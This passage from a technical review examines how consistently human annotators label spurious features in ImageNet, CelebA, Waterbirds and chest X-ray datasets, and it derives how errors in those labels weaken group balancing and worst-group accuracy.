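Five workers judged each class-feature pair. A feature counted as spurious if at least three workers chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if at least three chose "main object". This gave 160 spurious features and 1,000 core ones. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and for space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt, all five features were spurious. Singla and Feizi note that the method may miss features without a location, such as gender in CelebA.

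*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes and found 468 spurious features among 3,840. Together, the two studies cover 5,000 class-feature pairs, and the 630 spurious ones are spread over 357 classes.

### How often did the workers agree?

Neither study reported an agreement coefficient, a count of unanimous votes or a summary of the confidence ratings, but the data for measuring agreement exist. Singla and Feizi released the anonymised results of their study. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses all 5,000 verdicts. Its website has a page for each pair, showing the five votes, confidence ratings and reasons. Because the workers differed from pair to pair, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha would be the natural choice of coefficient.

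Percentage agreement alone would overstate how well workers agree, because only 12.6% of the pairs are spurious. Two workers who each answered "spurious" at random 12.6% of the time would agree on 78% of pairs. Agreement of 90% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.55.

The missing figure matters for anyone who uses the 160 spurious verdicts from the first study. Suppose workers err independently and equally often on core and spurious features. If each worker is wrong on 10% of pairs, about 9 of the 160 features are really core, even after a majority vote. If each is wrong on 20%, about 61 are. Core features are much more common than spurious ones, so even a low error rate on them produces many false spurious verdicts.

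Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, and they rejected short or generic reasons. These checks should keep out people who click at random, but they do not show whether the remaining workers understood the heatmaps. Workers earned 10 cents a task and averaged $8 an hour, so they spent about 45 seconds on each pair.

The votes were also less independent than you would expect from the number of workers. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, but they seem to have counted each pair once. Five judgements on each of 1,160 pairs make 5,800, or about 28 per worker. In the extension, 137 workers averaged 140 judgements each, which does match the total. One person's habitual way of reading a heatmap could therefore affect many verdicts.

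Singla and Feizi print two sets of answers in full, and both are unanimous. All five workers chose "main object" for a feature of the barn spider and for one of the ruffed grouse, so both count as core. Their reasons were less uniform: four of the five mentioned the spider's legs, but for the grouse two named the feathers, one the wing, and two just the bird or the object as a whole. Wang and colleagues print a less tidy case, a feature for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat:

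| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the ibex's leg and head |
| Main object | 3 | The red area is on the ibex |
| Background | 3 | The focus is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The focus is on the mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

The feature counts as spurious by three votes to two, and only four of the ten pairs of workers gave the same answer. The two dissenters thought the heatmap highlighted the animal, so they disagreed with the others about what was highlighted, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex. A kappa calculated from these votes would mix both kinds of disagreement, and separating them would require the workers' written reasons.

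The outcome also depends on the rule for counting votes. The workers split two, two and one over the three answers. Singla and Feizi count "background" and "separate object" together as spurious, which gives a majority for spurious. Choosing the most common single answer would have produced a tie, and requiring four votes out of five would have produced no verdict. The final dataset gives this feature the same label as one that all five workers called spurious.

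### What the 95% figure measures

Singla and Feizi report that their annotations generalise to 65 images per feature with 95% accuracy. This figure measures how consistently the heatmaps mark the same thing, not how reliable the verdicts are. They wanted to use the heatmaps as rough masks for a feature across many images, so they took the 65 images in each class that activated the feature most, about 5% of the class, and checked whether the heatmaps still marked the same thing in the lowest-ranked of these images.

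For each of the 160 spurious features, five workers compared the five highest-activation images of the 65 with the five lowest. They said whether the heatmaps focused on the same attribute or different ones, or whether one of the panels was unclear. For 152 features (95%), most of the workers chose "same".

A feature that always highlights the food on a plate would pass this test whether or not food is spurious for plates. If the original verdict was wrong, a pass shows only that Singla and Feizi can copy the error consistently to 65 images. The 95% also doesn't measure how often annotators agreed with each other about consistency, because a feature could pass by three votes to two. The check did not include the 1,000 core features.

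In the extension, Singla and colleagues tested all 5,000 pairs on the top 260 images, with three panels of heatmaps instead of two. The pass rate was 95.26% overall, 96.48% for core features and 86.83% for spurious ones. The main text requires a simple majority of the five workers for a pair to pass, but an appendix requires at least four, as does Wang and colleagues' account of the same check. If the stricter rule was used, at least four workers agreed that the heatmaps were consistent for most pairs, but this does not show that they agreed on whether a feature was core or spurious.

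### How the definition changes the verdict

In their first trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that an attribute is spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers correctly applied this definition when they marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog is still recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi then changed the definition so that anything belonging to the object, including its limbs, counts as core. Workers could have agreed perfectly with one another under either definition, but the two definitions would have led them to opposite answers about limbs.

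Wang and colleagues' written definitions bring some of the problem back. They call a feature core if it is part of the class object, and spurious if images of the class can lack it and images of other classes can contain it. A dog's legs fit both definitions, since they are part of the dog, but a photograph of its head still shows a dog and cats have legs too. This did not affect their workers, who answered the original questionnaire, but new annotators given these definitions would probably disagree more.

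Keys are labelled a spurious feature for the class "space bar". The label follows from the question annotators were asked, because the neighbouring keys are not part of the space bar. The case is still awkward, because a space bar is itself a key and people recognise it partly by its place below the letters. Adding noise to the highlighted regions reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on this class by 46 percentage points. The model therefore needs those regions, but this result doesn't separate the effect of noise on the other keys from the effect of noise on the space bar.

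ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which "plate" can mean either a dish or a main course served on one. The ImageNet class uses the second meaning, so food is most of the object. The workers were shown this definition, but the majority still called food spurious, presumably because they were thinking of the dish. Adding noise to the food lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 32 points, which Singla and Feizi present as an example of reliance on a spurious feature. I think the model was right to rely on the food. A high kappa would not have revealed the workers' mistake, because they could easily have all made it.

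Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. Singla and colleagues show one feature, probably mountains, that workers called spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for mountains, valley and volcano. A study of agreement therefore has to collect votes on each pair of class and feature.

A spurious feature can also be useful evidence. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but Singla and colleagues describe a photograph that their network classified correctly because of the flame, even though most of the stick was outside the frame. They also compared images wrongly assigned to a class with correctly assigned ones. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more and the core features less, so the spurious features pushed towards the mistake. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to avoid the mistake.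 Annotators who are asked what a model *should* ignore may reasonably want it to use the flame, even if they agree that the flame is not part of the match.

### Labels from two experts

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) use a narrower definition. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a model predict the class when the object is missing. For example, four ImageNet models classified photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds although no hummingbird was present.

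To find such features, they split each class score into components that capture the main variations among the training images, and selected ten components per class. For each component, a machine-learning researcher looked at a synthetic image that amplified it, the five training images with the highest values, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something outside the class, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps focused mostly away from the class object. These conditions address the confusion in the ibex example, because the researcher would reject a component if its heatmaps seemed to fall on the animal.

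The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 230 classes.

| | Singla and Feizi | Singla and colleagues, new classes | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 768 | 1,000 |
| Items judged | 1,160 | 3,840 | 10,000 |
| Labellers | 5 crowd workers per item | 5 crowd workers per item | 1 researcher, then a second person for the items marked spurious |
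| Rule for "spurious" | at least 3 of 5 | at least 3 of 5 | both |
| Final spurious items | 160 (13.8%) | 468 (12.2%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 264 | 230 |

Experts and crowd workers judged different features under different definitions, so the lower percentage in the last column does not mean that experts are stricter.

The second person accepted 95.5% of the first one's positive labels, but this again isn't inter-annotator agreement, because checking someone else's labels is not an independent judgement. Nobody rechecked the 9,663 components that the researcher had passed over at an average of 4.5 seconds each, so two of the four counts needed for kappa are missing. If the second person had checked every component and found no more spurious ones, the two would have agreed on 98% of their "spurious" labels, by the measure in the last row of the earlier table on rare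 features. If the second person had found 300 more, agreement would have been 67%.

Requiring both people to agree keeps doubtful features off the list but cannot recover any that the first person missed. This suits Neuhaus and colleagues, who wanted clear examples of harm. They could also test for harm using photographs that show the feature without the object. A model that labels a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present is wrong, whether or not people agree that the feeder is a spurious feature. Missed features would be a bigger problem for a researcher who wants a complete list of features to balance in training.

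### What the verdicts are used for

Wang and colleagues use the 630 spurious features to rank the images in each class. For each spurious feature of the class, they take the image's activation, subtract the class average and divide by the standard deviation. They then average these values to get the image's "spuriosity". They measure a model's bias as the difference in accuracy between the images with the highest and lowest spuriosity. To reduce this bias, they retrain the last layer on images with low spuriosity.

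On average, the 357 classes have fewer than two spurious features each, so a single vote can change a ranking considerably. If a class has only one spurious feature, chosen by a three-to-two vote, one changed vote would leave the class without a ranking. For plates, counting food as spurious lowers the scores of images that show little food. Retraining on the low-scoring images would then teach the model to rely less on food, which the class is supposed to contain.

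Wang and colleagues see the human's role as deciding which cues a model's performance should not depend on. On this view, two people who disagree about whether the flame on a matchstick is spurious may both be right, because they want different classifiers. The food on the plate is a different case, because the majority's answer conflicts with the class's written definition.

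## Do people agree on whether an image contains the feature?

Once someone has decided that a feature is spurious, annotators only have to say which images contain it. Two people who labeled gender in CelebA agreed on 97.7% of the images. For other features in the same study, agreement ranged from about 50%, which random guessing would produce, to 99.7%. There is little evidence for features outside of faces. There seems to be no published agreement figure for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and the figures for X-rays and everyday objects mostly compare people with a machine rather than with each other.

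### Faces

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labeled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes in the dataset, seeing only the cropped face. They disagreed on 23 images for "male", 101 for "blond hair" and 133 for "wearing lipstick". Across all attributes, disagreements ranged from 3 images for eyeglasses to 512 for high cheekbones.

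Wu and colleagues list the disagreements but not how often each annotator said yes, so a reader has to estimate kappa. If both annotators used each label about as often as CelebA does, kappa is about 0.95 for gender and 0.62 for blond hair. The estimate for blond hair would be 0.44 if the annotators called only 10% of people blond, and 0.68 if they called 20% blond. Even so, people agree much better on gender, the spurious feature in the standard CelebA task, than on blond hair, the class. For this pair of labels, that counts against the guess by Stromberg and colleagues that spurious-feature labels and class labels contain errors about equally often.

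An image's group depends on both its hair label and its gender label. The two annotators would have put between 87.6% and 89.9% of the images in the same group, depending on how many of the 23 gender disagreements were on images where they also disagreed about hair. Most of the uncertainty about which images belong in the "blond men" group therefore comes from the hair label.

Hair colour has no natural boundary between blond and light brown. The annotators disagreed even more often about brown hair (284 images) and black hair (232). Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *SpurLens* when they asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether the people in CelebA have blond hair. Its answers matched the labels for 96.6% of blond men but only 74.8% of non-blond women. In many of the mismatches that Hosseini and colleagues examined, the hair colour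 was ambiguous even to people.

Gender was easier for the annotators to label, but the correct answer is less clear. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the "male" attribute records how someone classified a person from their appearance, which may differ from the person's sex or gender identity. CelebA's documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they handled ambiguous cases. According to Wu and colleagues, it attributes the labels only to "a professional labeling company".

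### How consistent and accurate are CelebA's own labels?

Two new annotators can agree with each other even when the labels researchers download are wrong. Wu and colleagues tested the downloaded labels by comparing them across copies of the same photograph, then by checking a sample by hand.

CelebA contains many photographs more than once, with small differences in brightness or editing. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of these duplicates by computer and confirmed them by eye. For each attribute, they counted the pairs with conflicting labels and divided by the number of conflicts that random labels would produce. (Their text describes the divisor as the number of pairs expected to agree, but their results follow from the number expected to conflict.) Subtracting this ratio from one gives Scott's pi, the pooled coefficient.

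| Attribute | Conflicting pairs out of 5,068 | Scott's pi between copies | Estimated kappa between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair | 112 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| High cheekbones | 343 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

CelebA's labellers gave both copies of a face the same cheekbone label 93% of the time, although two independent annotators could not agree on cheekbones at all. Perhaps the same person labelled both copies, or the labelling company had a rule that the independent annotators did not know. Either way, the middle column measures one source's consistency with itself, not agreement between people.

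For the second test, Wu and colleagues chose the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed for at least 95% of images. Two people independently labelled at least 500 images with each original value and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The error rates of the original labels, measured against that consensus, were often very lopsided:

| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | "Yes" labels that were wrong | "No" labels that were wrong |
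|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Wearing hat | 14 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Goatee | 16 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| No beard | 34 | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two figures for the open mouth. The annotators agreed on baldness in 98.2% of images, but they judged that 43% of the people CelebA labels as bald were not bald. Most of their agreement was on people who obviously have hair. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier check by Terhörst and colleagues, which also found that wrong labels tend to be positive.

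For gender, the audit found 21 errors among 500 images labelled male and one among 563 labelled female, or about 2% overall. If those errors fell on images independently, around 180 of the duplicate pairs would have conflicting gender labels, but only 12 do. The errors usually affected both copies, so random slips can't explain most of them. The company may have labelled all photographs of a celebrity together. Some of the "errors" may also be correct labels, because the original labellers may have seen the whole photograph or recognised the person, while the auditors judged from a cropped face.

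Even a 4.2% error rate could matter for the smallest group. The training set has 68,261 images labelled male, so about 2,870 of them would show women. If these women are blond as often as the other women in CelebA (24%), roughly 690 of them are in the group of 1,387 "blond men". This is a rough estimate from 21 images, and women mislabelled as men may well be blond less often. But it suggests that gender labels could have a low error rate overall and a high one in the group that matters most. Checking those 1,387 images could settle the question.

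*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) reports that at least one third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. Each image has 40 labels, so the average error rate could be as low as 0.8% if each affected image had just one wrong label. The figure is a good reason to distrust CelebA as a whole, but a researcher can't determine from it whether the gender labels are usable.

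### Backgrounds

No annotator judged the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so the relevant question is how often a person looking at the finished image would disagree with the background label.

Several researchers have noticed images on which annotators are likely to disagree. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contain both land and water, and argue that assigning each such image to a single group loses information. Their examples show that ambiguous images exist, but not how common they are.

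*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) describes the problem as frequent. Its authors built their own version of the dataset from the same kinds of photographs and found many landscapes that were hard to tell apart, such as scenes where a very small body of water mostly reflected the surrounding trees. So they selected 200 clean land images and 300 clean water images, then rotated, zoomed, brightened and darkened them to generate 10,000 land and 9,000 water backgrounds. They don't say how many photographs they rejected as unclear, or whether a second person would have rejected the same ones.

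Their example suggests that most mismatches are water backgrounds that look like land. A lake surrounded by trees can look like a forest, but a bamboo forest rarely looks like a lake. If a tenth of the water backgrounds in the training set looked like land, about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would seem to be on land, almost twice the 56 that are labeled that way. The official minority group would still contain only true land backgrounds, but the training set would contain many more waterbirds in land-like scenes than the labels indicate.

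The corrected version of Waterbirds by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it keeps the original labels for land and water.

### Tubes in chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. The large public X-ray collections lack reliable drain labels, so several groups of researchers have made their own.

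For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers labelled 3,709 images of pneumothorax patients from the NIH-CXR14 collection. Neither had a medical background, but both first studied guides to reading X-rays. Each rated every image from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain) in steps of 0.25, or marked it as invalid. They kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain, so at least one annotator was unsure about, or considered unusable, up to 4.5% of the images. That is a low rate of expressed doubt, but it can't be converted into an agreement rate because two people can both be certain and give opposite answers.

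The same two people also labelled four types of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Damgaard and colleagues report kappas between these labels and PadChest's own, but not between the two annotators. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains. It was only "moderate", between 0.4 and 0.6, for endotracheal tubes, which reach the windpipe through the mouth, and for nasogastric tubes, which run through the nose to the stomach.

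A neural network produced 90.4% of PadChest's tube labels by reading radiologists' written reports, and physicians produced the rest, also from reports, so the abstract is generous in describing this as a comparison with experts. The kappa of 0.72 therefore reflects mistakes by the two annotators, mistakes by the network, and tubes that the radiologist saw but didn't mention. Two people looking at the same X-rays might agree better. But all 1,011 images came from patients whose reports mentioned at least one of the four tubes, so kappa could be lower in the whole collection, where tubes are much rarer.

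In a second experiment, Damgaard and colleagues trained a network on PadChest's labels and tested it against both sets of labels. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the tube higher than a random image without it. For nasogastric tubes, the AUC was 0.75 against PadChest's labels, 0.81 against the subset that came from physicians and only 0.68 against the non-experts' labels, so the non-experts probably had trouble identifying these tubes. For chest drains, the AUC was higher against the non-experts' labels (0.84) than against PadChest's (0.78), though results varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

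A board-certified radiologist had labelled drains in 1,592 NIH images, but Damgaard and colleagues excluded those patients from their own labelling to keep training and test data apart. No image has both kinds of label, so kappa between the non-experts and the radiologist is unknown. Damgaard and colleagues trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on images the non-experts had labelled, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two batches the radiologist had labelled. This is encouraging, since a detector trained on labels that missed many drains would probably have done worse on the radiologist's images. But AUC depends only on how a detector ranks images, so it can stay high even if the non-experts and the radiologist use different thresholds for deciding that an image shows a drain.

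As in CelebA, the class labels look less reliable than the labels for the spurious feature. Damgaard and colleagues compared NIH-CXR14's disease labels, which a program extracted from reports, with three sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images. Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it was close to chance. They suggest that a doctor needs more than an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia, whereas the image alone shows whether a tube is present. They also warn that crowd workers who spend less time on the task might not do as well as their annotators, who put considerable effort into learning it.

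### Where other medical labels come from

For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students labelled chest drains in CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. They worked independently, then reviewed the images on which they disagreed and discarded any they couldn't settle. They continued until they had 300 images showing both a pneumothorax and a drain. Kappa can be calculated from the students' first, independent labels if someone kept them. The final labels can't be used instead, because the review removed every disagreement.

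*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used these labels to train a classifier to detect drains in the rest of CheXpert. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, half of them with drains. With so few images, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.94. To avoid errors, the researchers kept only images that scored below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of validation scores, which would leave about a fifth of the collection.

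Other labels were made without a person looking for the feature in the image. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists listed terms for drains, such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", and a program searched for them in the reports of a third collection, MIMIC-CXR. The researchers trained a network on the matching images and used it to label drains in NIH-CXR14. Errors can occur when the radiologist writes the report, when the program searches it, and when the network is applied to images from a different hospital.

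*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CheXpert's "Support Devices" column as the spurious-feature label for pneumothorax. The column records whether any medical device is visible, so a patient with a pacemaker and no drain would count as "present". It would differ from the students' labels on many images even if both were perfectly accurate, because the students labelled only drains. For skin-cancer images, where the spurious feature is a ruler that doctors place next to a mole, *SpurCon* takes the labels from existing metadata.

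### SpurLens: people and an object detector

Hosseini and colleagues built SpurLens to find spurious features without human help. It prompts the language model GPT-4 for objects that often appear alongside a given object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector, OWLv2, then searches every image for each of these and gives a confidence score. SpurLens ranks the images by that score and treats the top of the list as images with the feature and the bottom as images without it.

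To check the detector, Hosseini and colleagues chose 20 object classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 25 from ImageNet. They asked people whether the feature was present in the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images of each class, about 400 images from COCO and 500 from ImageNet. On COCO, the annotators agreed with the detector on 89% of the highest-ranked images and 96% of the lowest-ranked, an average of 92.5%. On ImageNet, they agreed on 84% and 94.8%, an average of 89.4%. The detector's answer is "present" for exactly half the images, so chance agreement is 50% however the annotators answer, which gives a kappa of 0.85 for COCO and 0.79 for ImageNet.

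The study compared people with a machine, so these numbers don't measure whether people agree with each other about spurious features. It also used the images about which the machine was most confident. An image with a strip of road half hidden behind a parked car would probably fall in the middle of the confidence ranking, so the annotators would not have seen it. GPT-4 had also removed features that are hard to see or name, such as sunlight. This selection should make agreement higher than on typical images. But the figures don't give an upper limit for agreement between people, because some of the mismatches are probably false alarms by the detector that two people would both have recognised.

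In a second study, annotators labelled images for 20 object-feature pairs from COCO. Hosseini and colleagues used these labels to recalculate how much better a model recognises the object when the feature is present. Across the 20 pairs, the results correlated at 0.988 with those based on the detector's labels. This is good evidence that SpurLens puts the pairs in the right order, but weak evidence that the individual labels are correct. If the detector mislabelled the same share of images at random in every pair, all 20 effects would shrink by the same factor and the correlation would still be perfect.

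### Which features divide annotators?

The table shows agreement on single images. A dash marks a missing figure, and "≈" marks a value calculated from published ones. For CelebA, the calculated values use the prevalence in the dataset's own labels for the duplicate photographs.

| Question | Study | Images | Who is compared | Prevalence | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing eyeglasses? | Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 people | ≈5% | 99.7% | ≈0.97 |
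| Is the person male? | Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 people | ≈44% | 97.7% | ≈0.95 |
| Is the person wearing a hat? | Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 people | ≈3% | 98.6% | ≈0.74 |
| Is the person wearing lipstick? | Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 people | ≈48% | 86.7% | ≈0.73 |
| Is the hair blond? (class label) | Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 people | ≈16% | 89.9% | ≈0.62 |
| Is there a tracheostomy tube? | Damgaard and colleagues | 1,011 | 2 non-experts and labels from reports | – | – | 0.91 |
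| Is there a chest drain? | Damgaard and colleagues | 1,011 | 2 non-experts and labels from reports | – | – | 0.72 |
| Is there a chest drain? | *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | – | 2 students | – | – | – |
| Is the accompanying object present? (COCO) | Hosseini and colleagues | ≈400 | people and a detector | 50% by design | 92.5% | ≈0.85 |
| Is the accompanying object present? (ImageNet) | Hosseini and colleagues | ≈500 | people and a detector | 50% by design | 89.4% | ≈0.79 |
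| Is the background land or water? | – | – | – | 26% water in training | – | – |

The labels for hats and lipstick have almost the same kappa, although the annotators disagreed about lipstick nearly ten times as often. Hats are rare, so when annotators agreed about them, it was mostly that an image had no hat. Wu and colleagues classify attributes by percentage agreement alone, which puts hats among the most consistent attributes and lipstick in the middle category.

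The disagreements about hats and glasses were mostly about definitions. In all three images where the annotators disagreed about eyeglasses, the person had pushed the glasses onto their head. For hats, the difficult cases were mainly scarves, visors and other head coverings. Both annotators could see what was there, and one more sentence in the instructions would have settled most of these cases.

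Disagreement is harder to fix when a feature is a matter of degree, such as how blond someone's hair is or how much water a landscape contains. Instructions can set a threshold, but people still have to judge which side of it an image falls on, and many images will be close. The same applies to the attributes on which Wu and colleagues found the least agreement, such as high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces. A researcher who chose one of these as a spurious feature would form groups based largely on one annotator's personal judgment.

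Small and partly hidden features cause a different kind of error, because one person may overlook what another sees. This may explain why the non-experts did better on tracheostomy tubes than on nasogastric tubes, which are thin and run a long way through the body. What annotators can see also depends on how the image is cropped. Wu and colleagues judged 56% of CelebA's "wearing necklace" labels to be wrong, but they suspect the original labellers saw the full photograph, while their own annotators saw a crop that often cut the necklace off. For training a robust model, annotators should see the same crop that the model receives, since a necklace outside it can't influence the prediction.

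Some images don't show whether the feature is present. When Wu and colleagues cleaned CelebA's labels for open mouths, they found people holding a microphone in front of their face. They added a third value, "information not visible", and used it for 797 images. They also dropped 166 images as unusable, many of which had no visible face. Together these are less than 0.5% of CelebA's 202,599 images, although Wu and colleagues didn't check every image in the dataset by hand. An annotator who can only choose "yes" or "no" has to guess in such cases, and the guess looks the same in the dataset as any other label.

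## How do wrong labels change what a model learns?

A wrong spurious-feature label moves an image into the other group of the same class, whereas a wrong class label trains the model towards the wrong answer. If an annotator marks the background of a landbird in a forest as "water", the model still learns to call the bird a landbird, but the image joins the group of landbirds on water. Group balancing then multiplies the image's loss as though it were a rare case.

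Wrong labels move more images from the majority groups into the minority groups than the other way. The majority groups are large, so even a low error rate moves many of their images into the minority groups, which have few images of their own.

### From label to group to weight

Stromberg and colleagues calculate the effect for a simple case with two equally common classes and two feature values. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share π₀ of the data, so each majority group makes up 1/2 − π₀. All class labels are correct, but each spurious-feature label is wrong with probability p.

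Suppose there are 10,000 images, π₀ is 2% and p is 10%. Each class has 200 minority images and 4,800 majority images. The annotators correctly label 180 of the 200 as minority, but they also put 480 of the 4,800 there. The labelled minority group therefore has 660 images, and only 180 of them, or 27%, belong in it. This percentage is the group's *purity*. In symbols, the labelled minority share is

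π(p) = (1 − p)π₀ + p(1/2 − π₀).

The first term is the number of minority images labeled correctly, and the second is the number of majority images mislabeled as minority. Purity is the first term divided by their sum.

Downsampling now cuts every group to 660 images. Each labelled majority group has 4,340 images, so about 15% of them are kept, including about 3 of its 20 mislabelled minority images. Of the 2,640 images left, about 183 (6.9%) come from each true minority group, instead of the 25% that balancing was supposed to give.

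To write this in general form, add the correctly labelled minority images to the surviving mislabelled ones:

(1 − p)π₀ + pπ₀ × π(p) / (1/2 − π(p)).

The four groups now have a total size of 4π(p). Dividing by this gives the true share of each minority group after balancing:

(1 − p)π₀ / (4π(p)) + pπ₀ / (4(1/2 − π(p))).

Upweighting leads to the same formula. Each image labelled minority gets the weight 1/(4π(p)), and each image labelled majority gets 1/(4(1/2 − π(p))). Multiplying these weights by the shares of minority images that receive them gives the two terms above. In the example, the weight of a correctly labelled minority image falls from 12.5 to 3.8, because its group appears larger than it is. The 480 majority images in each class that are wrongly labelled minority also get 3.8, instead of about 0.5.

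| Error rate p | Labelled minority share | Purity | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 80% | 20.1% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 44% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 27% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 14% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 4% | 2.0% |

For error rates up to 10%, the last column is almost exactly a quarter of the purity. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) uses a framework that helps to explain why, treating each labelled group as a mixture of the true groups. Let α be the share of the labelled minority group that really belongs to the majority, so that purity is 1 − α, and let β be the share of the labelled majority group that really belongs to the minority. Each labelled group gets a quarter of the weight, so the true minority share is (1 − α + β)/4. When the minority is small and the error rate is low, β is tiny compared with the purity,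 so this share is close to a quarter of the purity. At 50% noise, the purity and β are both 4%, so the true minority share is 2%, or half the purity.

Purity, the fraction of examples labelled as the minority group that belong to it, falls to 50% when the labelling error rate p equals 2π₀, the minority's share of its own class. In the Waterbirds training set, that share is 5%. If annotators mislabelled 5% of the backgrounds, the group labelled "waterbirds on land" would contain about 53 waterbirds that are on land and 53 that are on water.

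If π₀ is 25%, the noise has no effect on balance. The groups are already the same size, so the errors move equal numbers of images in each direction. The labelled minority share is 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25p = 25% whatever p is, and the true share after balancing is also 25%. Stromberg and colleagues point out that this is why label noise hardly matters when they refit the last layer on validation images from Waterbirds, where half of each class appears on each background. Noise would matter more when balancing the training set, where the groups differ in size.

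### From weight to accuracy

Stromberg and colleagues prove that downsampling and upweighting lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as p rises. For π₀ below 25%, that accuracy falls steadily until it matches standard training at p = 1/2. The labels are then random, so all four labelled groups are the same size, every image gets a weight of 1, and balancing has no effect.

The proof starts from standard training, which doesn't use spurious-feature labels, so errors in them don't affect it. Its worst-group accuracy depends on the true minority share π in the training data. Balancing on noisy labels gives the same model as standard training on data with the minority share in the last column of the table. The remaining step is to show that worst-group accuracy falls as that share shrinks.

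The formula for worst-group accuracy is

Φ[(a² − cs²) / (2√(a² + c²s²))], where c = (1 − 4π) / (1 + 2π(1 − 2π)s²).

Here a is the distance between the average features of the two classes on the same background, and s is the distance between the two backgrounds within a class, both measured relative to the spread of the features. Φ is the cumulative distribution of that spread, for example the normal distribution. The number c measures how much the classifier relies on the background. It is zero when π is 25%, and the accuracy is then Φ(a/2). (The paper's statement of the result has a + cs in place of the square root, but its proof arrives at the form given here.)

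The same loss of balance can lower accuracy by very different amounts. In an example distribution from Stromberg and colleagues, with π₀ = 2%, a is about 4.6 and s is about 15.8. The formula gives a worst-group accuracy of 98.9% with perfect labels, 97.4% at 5% noise, 94.9% at 10% and 46% at 50%. If a and s are both 3, the accuracies are 93.3%, 87.4%, 82.2% and 65%. So 10% noise lowers worst-group accuracy by 4 points in the first case and 11 in the second, although the true minority share drops from 25% to 6.9% in both. Accuracy depends on how well the network's features separate the classes as well as on the shares in the table, which follow from counting.

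Some evidence from outside this model suggests that balance is what matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes most of the method's improvement in worst-group accuracy to better group balance in the held-out data. The paper rejects its initial explanation, which was based on the geometry of trained networks and the behaviour of their training algorithm. If balance is the main cause, labelling errors that undo it should remove most of the improvement.

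### Which assumptions fail in practice?

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups.
- Each group's features are spread symmetrically around their average, with the same spread in every group.
- Changing the background shifts the average features by the same amount in both classes, in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.
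- Training fits only a linear last layer, with squared loss and unlimited data.
- All class labels are correct.
- Every spurious-feature label is wrong with the same probability, whatever the image shows.

Real annotators make errors that are neither symmetric nor independent of the image. In CelebA, annotators disagree even about the class label, blond hair. The errors that Wu and colleagues found in its gender labels were asymmetric, because most were on images labelled male. They also depended on the image, because they tended to affect both copies of a photograph.

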